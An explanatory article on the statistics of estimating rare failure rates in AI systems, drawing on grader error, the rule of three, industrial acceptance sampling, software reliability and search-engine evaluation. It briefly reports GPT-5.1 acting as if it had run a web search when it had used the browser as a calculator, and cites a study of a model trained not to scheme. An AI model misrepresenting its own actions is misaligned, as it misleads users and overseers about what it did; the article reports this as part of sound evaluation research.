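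*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a grader that agrees with people 80% of the time can still be off by 20 percentage points on average. When OpenAI tested GPT-5, people agreed with the company's AI grader on 75% of claims, and the grader marked 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims wrong. If the 75% held for a random sample of those claims, people would have marked between 20.5% and 29.5% of them wrong. They would have disagreed with the grader on 25% of the claims, and the grader could have been alone in rejecting at most 4.5%, so people would have rejected at least 20.5% that the grader accepted. People may have been mistaken in some of the disagreements.

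Lee and colleagues assume that testers have a rule for settling disagreements between human graders. Pinterest checks its AI grader against the majority vote of three people. If each person wrongly flags 2% of good items, independently of the others, the majority wrongly flags only 0.12%. That is still twelve times the error rate of the chatbot with 10 failures in 100,000 responses. People are also likely to make the same mistakes on borderline items, so the majority would wrongly flag more than 0.12%.

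Wrong reference answers, like a grader's false positives, cause correct responses to be counted as errors, and they account for a growing share of recorded errors as models improve. For a system with a true error rate of 1%, SimpleQA's faulty questions (about 3% of the total) could raise the measured rate to about 4%. People who check the grader by hand won't find these faults if they use the same answer key.

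### OpenAI's rates for rare failures

In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI warns that its automatic labels "may be limited in their precision especially for low prevalence behaviors". Precision is the share of flags that are correct. OpenAI forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 conversation turns, but a false positive rate of 0.0086% would produce that many flags even if there were no real violations. People could rule this out by checking good responses, but they would need to read about 35,000 of them without finding a false flag. Reading the flagged responses would be much quicker because there would be only about nine per 100,000 turns.

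OpenAI mainly uses these rates to compare models. If the false positive rate is the same for both models, it cancels out when testers subtract one rate from the other, but it still distorts the percentage change. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40% from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.05% to 0.07%. If 0.03 percentage points of each rate were false flags, the real rate would double, from 0.02% to 0.04%. But if the false positive rate were 0.02 percentage points higher for the newer model, the real rate would not rise at all.

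OpenAI can check its forecasts against actual use after a model's release, but this does not show whether the grader is accurate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues use the same AI graders for the forecast and the later measurement. The forecast and the measurement can therefore match even if both include the same false positives. The paper lists the need for accurate graders among the method's limitations.

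### Can an AI grade an AI?

Some readers of Oumi's study objected that one AI model can't validly grade another, because both make mistakes. Webb replies that all measurements contain error, that statistics can account for it, and that using AI graders is standard practice, including at Google. The last point is weak, because standard practice is often to publish scores without correcting for the grader's mistakes. But the statistical argument is sound if people have measured those mistakes on the same kind of responses.

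Grading can also be easier than answering. GPT-5 had the reference answer when it graded each Overview, so it did not need to know the answer itself. The objection is stronger when there is no reference answer and the model under test is at least as good as the grader, as may happen when a company uses an older model to test a new one. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction for the grader's errors can reduce the number of human grades needed by more than half.

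An AI grader is more useful for finding extremely rare failures than for estimating their rate. Suppose one in 7 million AI Overviews violates Google's content policies, and a grader wrongly flags one in a million. Among 7 million Overviews, it would flag about seven acceptable ones and at most one real violation. People could read all the flagged Overviews in a few minutes, but they wouldn't know how many violations the grader had missed.

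## What industrial inspection says about a test with few or no failures

A system that passes every case in a test has a measured error rate of zero, but it may still fail in use. Factory inspectors, doctors and safety engineers also have to decide how much such a result proves, and much of their arithmetic applies to AI systems.

### The rule of three

As before, if each response fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n responses contain no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%, since any higher rate would give a clean test less than one time in twenty:

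**(1 − p)^n = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

**Upper limit ≈ 3 / n**

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The statistician James Hanley explained it to doctors in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not one of 2%. The approximation is good when n is above 30.

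| Responses graded, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 2,800 | about 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 21 million | 1 in 7 million |

The second row comes from a real test. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite a 2025 study of an OpenAI model trained not to scheme, which found no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. The true rate could still have been about one in 930. If users gave the model a million such tasks a day, that rate would produce over 1,000 failures a day.

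"Zero is not a rate", as Reichherzer and colleagues put it, and when two models both show no failures, the test can't show which one fails less often. They trained a small open model to write safer code for checking secret tokens. The original and retrained models would typically both show no failures in 2,000 runs each, so a test of that size could not show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that it had. Other estimators can avoid many of these runs, but they require extra assumptions.

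To claim fewer than one failure in 7 million, testers need 21 million responses with no failures found. At a minute each, 175 people would need a year to grade them. The claim also assumes that the graders catch every failure. If they catch only half, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles, and the testers need 42 million responses to make the same claim.

The runs must be independent too. Suppose the 2,800 runs had been 28 random prompts tried 100 times each. Even if the model always failed on a tenth of all such prompts, the test would find no failures about 5% of the time.

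Critics, like vendors who ignore the rule, can mislead readers if they report the upper limit as the failure rate. It is wrong to report a clean test of 2,800 runs as "a failure rate of 0.1%", because 0.1% is the highest rate that the test has not ruled out. A model that fails once in a billion runs would almost certainly get the same result.

Adding up upper limits exaggerates the failure rate even more. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's pessimistic estimates compound when people combine probabilities. Suppose testers look for ten kinds of failure, grade 1,000 responses for each and find none. Each kind has an upper limit of 0.3%, so the ten limits add up to 3%. But if the ten rates added up to 3%, the chance of finding no failures in all ten tests would be less than one in a trillion. The correct upper limit for the combined rate is still 0.3%.

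### When the test finds a few failures

If a test finds a small number of failures, a larger number replaces the 3 in the formula.

| Failures found | 95% upper limit | Responses needed to support "under 1 in 100,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 630,000 |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 775,000 |
| 10 | 17.0 / n | 1.7 million |

These limits hold only if testers choose the sample size beforehand. Suppose they plan to grade 300,000 responses, find one failure, and decide to continue to 474,000, hoping to find no more. A system that fails exactly once in 100,000 queries would pass the original test 5% of the time, but about 7.6% of the time with the extension. Testers may extend a test if they included the extension in the original plan and accounted for it when calculating the risk of error, as industrial inspectors do.

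### Accepting or rejecting a batch

According to *New DoD Quality Assurance Practices* (Richter and Lorber, 1994), a report for the US Department of Defense, factories before the Second World War generally inspected every item or a fixed share of each batch, such as 10%. Inspecting a fixed share protects large batches much better than small ones. If 1% of items are defective, a 10% sample from a batch of 100 misses the single defect 90% of the time, while a 10% sample from a batch of 10,000 almost always catches at least one of the 100 defects. The chance of catching a defect depends mainly on the number of items inspected. For the same reason, a random sample of 1,000 AI responses is about as informative about a billion responses as about a million.

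Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed tables of better sampling plans at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the late 1920s and early 1930s. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the US military used acceptance sampling for bullets during World War II because testing every bullet would have left none to ship. Army and Navy tables and wartime research at Columbia University led to Military Standard 105A in 1950. The International Organization for Standardization adopted a later version as ISO 2859 in 1974, according to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*.

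In a simple sampling plan, inspectors take a random sample of n items from a batch and accept the batch if no more than c of those items are defective, where c is the acceptance number. NIST stresses that the aim is to decide whether to accept the batch, not to estimate its quality.

The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good batch, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad one. The two sides first have to agree on what counts as good and bad. The acceptable quality level is the defect rate at which the plan should nearly always accept a batch. The consumer also picks a higher defect rate at which the plan should rarely accept one. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives 5% as the standard value for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's risk.

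For a large batch with defect rate p, the chance of acceptance is the binomial probability of finding c or fewer defects:

**P(accept) = sum from i = 0 to c of [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)**

Plotting this probability against p gives the plan's operating characteristic curve. The table shows points on the curves of three plans that all reject a batch with 1% defects about 90% of the time.

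| True defect rate | Accepted: 230 items, no defects allowed | Accepted: 390 items, one allowed | Accepted: 530 items, two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 79% | 94% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 32% | 42% | 51% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For the first plan, the formula reduces to (1 − p)^230. The plan protects the customer well, but it rejects about 21% of batches with a defect rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the customer's limit. Inspecting 390 items and allowing one defect cuts that rejection rate to 6%, and inspecting 530 and allowing two cuts it to under 2%.

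Inspectors can often get similar protection with less work by sampling in two stages. In one example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, they inspect 88 items, accept the batch if they find at most one defect, and reject it if they find four or more. If they find two or three, they inspect another 88 and accept the batch if the total across both samples is at most four. This gives about the same protection as a single sample of 134 with up to three defects allowed, but needs fewer inspections on average.

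The acceptable quality level does not guarantee the quality of what the customer receives, though it is easy to misread that way. A plan that inspects 20 items and allows one defect accepts 94% of batches with a 2% defect rate, so its acceptable quality level is a little under 2%. It also accepts about half of batches with an 8% defect rate. A company whose product passed such a test has therefore not shown that fewer than 2% of its items are defective.

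A rule of "no failures allowed" can be equally misleading. A plan that inspects 20 items and allows no defects accepts a batch with 1% defects 82% of the time. The plan that allows two defects in 530 accepts such a batch only 10% of the time. In June 1987, the US Department of Defense ordered acceptable quality levels removed from its specifications and kept only plans that allow no defects. Richter and Lorber report that published quality levels had led Congress and the public to think the military would willingly pay for defective goods. But the department gave little guidance on how to use the new plans, and contractors and government inspectors often inspected everything instead, at great expense.

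### What happens to rejected batches

When inspectors reject a batch, a factory can check every item in it and replace the defective ones. The average outgoing quality is the defect rate that remains across all batches after this process:

**Average outgoing quality = P(accept) × p × (N − n) / N**

N is the batch size. Rejected batches leave with no defects, so the only remaining defects are in the uninspected part of accepted batches.

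*Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an example with batches of 2,000 items, samples of 50 and up to two defects allowed per sample. If 4.5% of incoming items are defective, about 2.7% of outgoing items are, which is the highest average defect rate this plan can produce. If 10% of incoming items are defective, the outgoing rate is only about 1.1%, because inspectors reject most batches and remove the defective items. The factory can therefore guarantee a maximum average defect rate without knowing the quality of incoming items.

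ISO 2859 also has rules for switching between plans. Inspectors move to a tighter plan after a run of bad batches and to a lighter one after a good record. For batches of 151 to 280 items and a nominal quality level of 1%, the related American standard normally requires a sample of 50 with one defect allowed. The tightened plan requires a sample of 80, still with one defect allowed. When inspectors follow the switching rules, these two plans together distinguish good suppliers from bad ones about as well as a single plan that samples 233 items per batch.

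### Why factories turned to controlling the process

Acceptance sampling works when defects are common enough to appear in a sample. By the 1980s, some manufacturers were aiming for a few defects per million parts. To show that a supplier had fewer than three defects per million, an inspector would have to test a million parts without finding a defect, and most deliveries contain far fewer parts than that.

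*Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) calculates how little sampling helps when defects are this rare. A factory receives 1,000 parts a day from a supplier with three known defects in its last million parts. Without inspection, a delivery has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects. Inspecting 260 parts and finding no defects raises the chance to 99.7%, and inspecting 760 raises it to 99.9%. A bad delivery usually contains one bad part, so inspecting a quarter of the parts finds it only a quarter of the time.

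Inspecting finished goods only identifies what must be thrown away or fixed, after the factory has paid to make it. The alternative is to prevent defects by monitoring and adjusting production, with tools such as control charts. Ford began requiring this of its suppliers in the early 1980s. Richter and Lorber write that American manufacturers adopted it because Japanese competitors were getting higher quality while spending less on scrap and repairs.

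W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician and a leader of this movement, proposed a rule for when to inspect. A factory should inspect every item if the defect rate is higher than the cost of inspecting one item divided by the cost of letting a defect through, and no items otherwise. If checking an answer costs $1 and a wrong answer about a drug dose does $10,000 of damage on average, people should check every such answer once more than one in 10,000 is wrong. If a wrong answer to a trivia question costs ten cents, a $1 check is never worthwhile. Deming's rule assumes that the defect rate is known, which makes it difficult to apply to a new system.

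AI companies can't yet fully copy the factory solution. A manufacturer knows that a worn tool makes holes too wide, and can measure the wear before any hole is out of tolerance. A developer can control the training data and process, but has no comparable measurement that predicts which queries a model will get wrong.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft control software has to be much more reliable than car parts. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years to produce just one failure.

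Fixing the faults found in testing does not remove the problem. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from a military-style command and control system that was repaired after each failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the total was 70 times the average. Testers find the frequent faults first, so later repairs remove rarer ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

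A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that earlier failure-free running does not show that the repaired version is as reliable as before, because a bad repair could make it much worse. The same doubt applies more broadly to a retrained AI model, since training can change its responses to any query.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The United States then had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about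 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as safe as human drivers. Crashes that cause only injuries are more frequent, so researchers can compare injury rates sooner.

Some software systems can be tested for reliability. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli also make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. In their example, a system that receives one input a month and processes it in a tenth of a second would need only 16 days of testing for the same one-in-a-billion target. They add that checking whether each answer is correct often takes far longer than producing it.

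Chatbots and search summaries are closer to this exception than to flight control, because many copies of a model can answer test queries at once. At 13.7 billion searches a day, Google receives 21 million in a little over two minutes, so it has enough queries to test for a failure rate of one in 7 million. Deciding which responses failed takes more work than collecting the queries.

### Using what is already known

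Unlike the rule of three, a Bayesian analysis uses what testers already knew. It starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test, and updates that distribution with the test results.

Several priors are meant to assume nothing about the failure rate, but they give different estimates. Suppose a test has no failures in n = 2,800 runs. If every failure rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible at the start, the average estimate after the test is 1 / (n + 2), or about one in 2,800. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.5 / (n + 1), or about one in 5,600. Williams and colleagues use the Jeffreys formula so that OpenAI never forecasts a rate of exactly zero for a type of failure it has not seen.

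*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such disagreements are a reason to use real prior evidence, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". A deliberately cautious limit can lead to bad decisions. For example, a hospital that treats 3/n as the actual risk of a new procedure might keep using an older one that is more dangerous.

The obvious prior evidence for an AI model is its predecessor's record. Suppose people graded a million responses from the old model and found three failures, and the new model has none in 2,800. The new test alone gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1,070 per million. If we assume that the two models fail equally often and combine the results, the limit falls to about 8 per million. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the assumption.

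OpenAI's production data show how risky that assumption is. Williams and colleagues report that, in ordinary ChatGPT traffic, the rate of responses that broke OpenAI's rules on hate was 11 per 100,000 for GPT-5, 38 for GPT-5.1, 18 for GPT-5.2 and 39 for GPT-5.4. The rate roughly tripled, then halved, then doubled. Tripling the limit of 8 per million to allow for such changes still gives only 24 per million, so the old record is useful. But a new model can also fail in ways that its predecessor did not. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, and no count from an earlier model would have included that failure.

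Engineers also use expert judgement as prior evidence. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, study what a cautious person can conclude from the judgement of an expert who is confident but not certain. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a model fails less than once in 100,000 queries. In the worst case, there is a 1% chance that the model fails on every query, so the probability that it fails on the next one is about 1%.

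Even a small test then helps a lot. After 2,800 clean runs, the model clearly doesn't always fail, so the worst-case probability that the next query fails drops to about 1.1 in 100,000, or about 2.4 in 100,000 if the expert was only 90% sure. Both are far below one in 930, the limit the test supports alone. But the calculation depends on the expert's confidence being justified, and the 2,800 runs aren't enough to check that, because they would probably also be clean if the true rate were one in 10,000. When the expert works for the company selling the model, a customer has good reason to ask for the evidence behind the 99%.

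### What carries over to AI

A batch of bolts stays the same between inspection and sale, but the queries sent to an AI system keep changing, so a test with no failures on March's queries sets no firm limit on the failure rate in April. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary software, which can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another because people use it differently.

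Users also adapt to the system. If one person posts a working jailbreak online, thousands of others may copy it, and a failure rate measured before the post is then too low. A random sample of past traffic therefore cannot put an upper limit on the failure rate after users learn a new jailbreak.

The formula for average outgoing quality doesn't apply to live responses, because it depends on removing defects from rejected batches before customers receive them. A company that grades yesterday's chatbot responses and finds too many failures can't take back what people have already read, but it can withhold a new model. The closest equivalent of a batch is therefore the set of responses that a candidate model gives to a sample of recent queries, and the decision is whether to release the model.

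Suppose a company decides that a model may give seriously harmful health advice in no more than one in 10,000 health conversations, and accepts a 5% risk of releasing a model exactly at that limit. It could grade 30,000 conversations and allow no failures, but this test would block a model that fails a tenth as often as the limit allows about 26% of the time. With 63,000 conversations and two failures allowed, the test would block that better model less than 3% of the time. Grading the larger sample at a minute per conversation would take about 1,050 hours, or half a year's work for one person.

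The company must also decide in advance how many attempts a model gets. A model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a single test. If developers make ten small changes that don't affect its failure rate, and test each version on a new sample, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. Tighter rules after a failed test would reduce this risk, as they do under ISO 2859, and so would publishing the number of versions that failed.

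OpenAI has tried a rule of this kind. Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur above a threshold rate in ChatGPT traffic. They assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new kinds. They accepted a 5% total risk of missing one above the threshold, or 0.5% for each kind.

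A kind of misbehaviour expected to appear 20 times has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The threshold was therefore 20 appearances in about 700,000 responses, or 0.00286%. The rule of three would have given a limit of 0.0004%, but only for a single kind of failure that the audit could recognise from one example.

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, a kind just below the threshold could still occur about 70,000 times a day. The result also depends on whether the audit can notice ten examples among 700,000 responses, and there is little evidence that it can. OpenAI had checked this on one earlier case, the use of the browser as a calculator, which was fairly common.

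The registered plan did make later changes visible. Williams and colleagues revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the results, and recorded the revision. After looking, they found errors in the figures they had used to compare their method with simpler ones. The corrections made their method look worse, and they published both the original and corrected results.

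## How search engine evaluation chooses and weighs queries

A million people may send a search engine one query on the same day that a single person sends another. Anyone who tests the engine must therefore decide whether to count each distinct query once or weight it by how often people send it. Researchers have tested search systems on sets of queries since the 1950s, and the way they weight those queries can change an error rate a thousandfold.

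The main tool of search engine evaluators is the test collection, which consists of documents, queries and a record of which documents are relevant to each query. Evaluators run every query, score each list of results and average the scores. The simplest score is the share of the first ten results that are relevant.

Another score, average precision, also reflects the order of the results and any relevant documents the system missed. Testers go down the list and, at each relevant document, calculate what share of the documents so far are relevant. They average these shares, counting zero for each relevant document the system didn't find. If a query has two relevant documents and a system ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1 and 0.5, so the score is 0.75. If the system finds only the one ranked first, the score is 0.5.

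### From Cranfield to TREC

This method took shape at Cranfield in England, as Sanderson recounts in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (2010). Cyril Cleverdon compared four ways of indexing 18,000 papers by searching them with 1,200 questions. Each question had one target paper, and a search succeeded if it found that paper. For a second collection in the 1960s, Cleverdon asked researchers to write down the problem each of their recent papers addressed. His students then checked all 1,400 documents in the collection against more than 200 of these questions.

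In 1992, NIST began an annual evaluation called the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), with far larger collections and usually 50 new queries a year. TREC calls its queries topics, because each comes with a description of what the searcher wants. Voorhees's *Overview of TREC 2004* explains that the people who judge the documents, called assessors, also write the topics, based on their own interests. They first search the collection to estimate how many relevant documents each topic has. In its early years, TREC rejected topics with too many or too few.

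That rule makes sense for comparing systems, since a topic on which every system succeeds or every system fails does not help to rank them. But it also removes questions that hardly any document answers, so a TREC test would probably have left out "How many rocks should I eat?"

TREC gives every topic the same weight in the average because, in Voorhees's words, "all users are assumed to be equally important". She mentions the alternative of giving more weight to topics with a larger number of relevant documents. Equal weights treat users equally only if the same number of people ask about each topic, but on a public search engine, more people search for some topics than others.

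### One popular query and a thousand rare ones

Suppose a million people ask a search engine the same question and all get the right answer. Another 1,000 people each ask a different question, and 200 of them get a wrong answer.

| What counts as one item | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unique query | 200 | 1,001 | 20% |
| Each search | 200 | 1,001,000 | 0.02% |

The 0.02% is the chance that a search picked at random gets a wrong answer, so multiplying it by the number of searches gives the expected number of wrong answers. The 20% is the share of distinct questions that the engine gets wrong. Engineers can use it to judge how wide a range of questions the engine can handle, and it is also the risk of a wrong answer for a person with an unusual question. Someone who knows only the 0.02% will trust the engine too much on rare questions.

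If one of 1,000 unique queries accounted for 99.9% of traffic and the engine got only that query wrong, its error rate would be 0.1% by unique query and 99.9% by traffic. Google's figure of one content policy violation per 7 million unique queries also doesn't account for how often people search each query.

The choice also affects how many wrong answers a test finds. A tester who draws 1,000 searches at random from this traffic will get about one rare question on average, and will find no wrong answers 82% of the time. If the tester draws 100 unique queries instead, about 20 of the answers will be wrong, but the results must then be weighted by query popularity to estimate the error rate in traffic.

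The choice of weights can reverse the result of an evaluation. *Search evaluation at Google* (Huffman, 2008) describes a change that made the search engine treat more words as synonyms. The change looked quite positive on a sample that gave every affected query equal weight. Google then weighted the queries by how much the change was likely to affect users, so that a query with new results in the top three places counted for more than one whose ninth and tenth results swapped places. The weighted sample showed that the change had gone much too far. In Chinese, for example, the engine was treating "small" and "big" as synonyms. Weighting by impact resembles the severity factor in the formula for expected harm, although a change in the top results is only a rough guide to how much harm a user suffers.

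Huffman also warns against judging a change by examples, since almost any change will improve a few queries. He imagines an engineer who wants to move every page whose title begins with T up three places and can show several queries where this works. The same caution applies to collections of absurd AI answers on social media, which prove that failures happen but not how often.

A fixed set of past queries also misses the 15% of daily Google searches that are new. If an engine fails on 5% of new queries and 1% of the others, its overall error rate is 1.6%, but a test on past queries will put it at 1%. In 2008, Google dealt with this by testing on representative samples of the queries that people were sending. Testers need to keep drawing fresh samples so that new queries are included in their true proportion.

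### How many queries a comparison needs

Most systems do very well on some queries and very badly on others. Sanderson compares three sets of results from one year of TREC, A, B and C, whose mean scores over 50 topics were 0.281, 0.324 and 0.373. Scores on single topics ranged from 0.01 to 0.87. A did as well as B or slightly better on 16 of the 50 topics, so a test on only those 16 would have ranked A equal to or above B. C beat B by about the same margin as B beat A, but the difference between B and C varied so erratically from topic to topic that it is harder to say which of them was better. *Overview of the Reliable Information Access Workshop* (Harman and Buckley, 2009) describes a 2003 summer workshop that analysed failures on 45 TREC topics to understand this variation.

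In *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, Voorhees and Buckley (2002) used past TREC results to estimate how often repeating a comparison with a different set of topics of the same size would change the winner. They calculated this for sets of up to 25 topics and extrapolated to larger ones. The error rates were higher than they expected, and they urged researchers to be careful about declaring a winner, especially with few topics.

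Advice on how many queries to use has varied widely. *A few good topics* quotes a 1976 recommendation that fewer than 75 queries are of little use, 250 are usually acceptable and 1,000 are sometimes needed. Buckley and Voorhees, in *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*, supported a looser rule of at least 25 and preferably 50. A 2008 study by Webber and colleagues arrived at 150.

Much of this disagreement disappears once testers state how small a difference they want to detect. Work by Sakai in 2014, as Roitero and colleagues note, emphasises the link between the number of topics and statistical power, which is the chance that a test detects a real difference. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the standard approximation is:

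**Queries needed ≈ 7.85 × (standard deviation of the differences / average difference)²**

Testers can compare two systems by the difference between their scores on each query. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, testers need about 31 queries to detect an average difference of 0.1, 126 to detect 0.05, and 785 to detect 0.02. A set of 50 queries is therefore enough to detect large improvements but will usually miss small ones.

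All these recommendations are for comparing systems, which takes far fewer queries than measuring how often a rare failure occurs. By the rule of three, a system with no failures on 50 random queries could still have a failure rate of up to 6%.

### The Robust track and the geometric mean

TREC consists of separate competitions called tracks. In 2003 it added the Robust track, which concentrated on the topics where systems did worst. "Users remember abject failures," Voorhees wrote when introducing it, and a few of them can make a person stop using a system, yet they barely lower its average over many topics. The first year's results strongly suggested that tuning a system to raise its average mostly improves its performance on topics where it already does well, and sometimes reduces it on the worst ones.

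The 2004 track used 250 topics, because measures that focus on the worst results are unstable on small sets. Fifty were known to be difficult. Most earlier systems had scored poorly on them, but at least one had done well, so a good result was possible. TREC also asked each system to predict which topics it would do worst on, and none was particularly good at this. A system that predicts poorly can't avoid its failures simply by declining to answer hard queries.

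That year TREC also introduced a measure based on the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root:

**Geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)**

Suppose a system scores 0.05, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 on four queries, and its developers can make one of two changes.

| Version | Scores | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.438 | 0.299 |
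| Improve the best query | 0.05, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.463 | 0.308 |
| Improve the worst query | 0.10, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.450 | 0.356 |

Improving the best query raises the ordinary mean more, but improving the worst query raises the geometric mean more, because the geometric mean depends on proportional gains and the worst score has doubled.

Real systems can switch rank in the same way, depending on which mean is used. One company, Sabir Research, entered several versions of its system in the 2005 track. NIST's *Robust track results* lists one version with an ordinary mean of 0.2285 and a geometric mean of 0.1028, and another with 0.1839 and 0.1142, respectively. The first version's ordinary mean was 24% higher, but its geometric mean was lower. Another team that year found that query expansion, which adds related words to a query, significantly raised the average but seriously hurt the weakest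 topics, according to NIST's *Proceedings* (2005).

The geometric mean is less useful for AI answers that testers grade as right or wrong. A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, so testers add a small constant to every score, and the result then depends on the constant. If a system scores 0.5 on 49 queries and zero on one, its geometric mean is about 0.40 with a constant of 0.00001 and 0.47 with a constant of 0.01. When every score is either 0 or 1, the geometric mean depends only on how many answers are wrong, so it ranks systems exactly as the ordinary error rate does. It would add information only if testers ran each query many times and used the share of good responses as that query's score.

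Even then, the geometric mean reflects a preference about fairness between queries, not the number of failures. Raising a query's success rate from 5% to 10% improves the mean as much as raising it from 25% to 50%. If equally many people send both queries, the larger increase spares five times as many people a bad response. The measure also doesn't account for how serious each failure is.

### Judging only what some system found

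TREC's collections are too large for assessors to check every document, as Cleverdon's students could. Voorhees calculates that judging 800,000 documents for a single topic, at 30 seconds each, would take more than 6,500 hours. TREC instead pools the top results for each topic, usually 100 from each of many of the competing systems, and assessors judge only the documents in that pool. TREC assumes that all the others are irrelevant.

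This assumption can penalise a system that did not contribute to the pool. Suppose six of a new system's first ten results are relevant, but earlier systems returned only four of those six. The new system will score 40% for those ten results instead of 60%.

Justin Zobel estimated this bias by removing the relevant documents that only one system had found and scoring that system again. In the 1996 TREC collection, these documents had raised a system's score by 0.5% on average and 3.5% at most. Such small differences are strong evidence that the collection allowed a fair comparison of those systems, but weaker evidence that it would do so for a system that works quite differently from them, because that system may find many relevant documents that none of them returned.

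Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues point out in *Bias and the Limits of Pooling for Large Collections* that pools also cover a smaller share of a collection as it grows. One 2004 track used a collection of about 25 million web pages. It pooled the top 85 results from two entries by each of 17 groups, so assessors saw at most 2,890 pages per topic, about 0.01% of the collection.

Pooling counts unexamined documents as irrelevant, which makes a search system look worse than it is. A company that looks for failures only among AI responses flagged by users or filters makes the opposite error, because it counts the responses it didn't examine as acceptable and so overstates the system's quality.

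### How Google tests changes to Search

Google evaluates its search results with human ratings and experiments on real users. More than 10,000 quality raters worldwide follow published guidelines to judge how well a page meets the need behind a query and how trustworthy it is. In side-by-side tests, raters see results with and without a proposed change and say which they prefer. Their ratings do not directly change any page's position.

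Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* lists 719,326 search quality tests, 124,942 side-by-side experiments, 16,871 live traffic experiments and 4,781 launches in 2023. These counts measure how much testing Google did, not the share of results that raters found wrong. A rater who prefers one set of results in a side-by-side experiment also may not know whether either set is accurate.

In a live experiment, Google typically starts by giving a new feature to 0.1% of users and compares them with a control group. It looks at what people click, how many searches they make, how long they take to click and how often they give up. These measures are good at detecting changes that affect many searches slightly, but they can easily miss rare, serious failures.

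At 13.7 billion searches a day, a test group of 0.1% of users would make about 13.7 million. If a new feature gave a dangerous answer once in 10,000 searches, the group would see about 1,370 dangerous answers a day. Even if users gave up after every one, the share of abandoned searches would rise by at most 0.01 percentage points. If people normally abandon 30% of searches, chance alone could make two groups of this size differ by about 0.03 points in a day. Users who believe a wrong answer may also stop searching sooner, which could look like an improvement.

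Testing on typical queries before a launch can also miss queries that people make afterwards, because a new feature changes what people search for. After introducing AI Overviews in 2024, Google reported that people were asking longer and more complex questions. It also saw nonsensical new searches that seemed designed to produce errors.

### Scoring answers instead of documents

An AI system that writes an answer needs a different test from one that returns a list of documents. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how TREC adapted its methods for retrieval augmented generation, in which a system finds documents and then writes an answer based on them. Each system had to answer each of 105 queries in up to 400 words and cite a source for each sentence.

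The queries were two or three sentences long. An automated process wrote them from groups of related searches, and no user had sent them in that form, so they have no traffic share by which testers could weight the results. Human judgments of the retrieved documents cover only 22 queries, fewer than even the looser minimum of 25. Assessors picked those queries by preference, so they are not a random sample.

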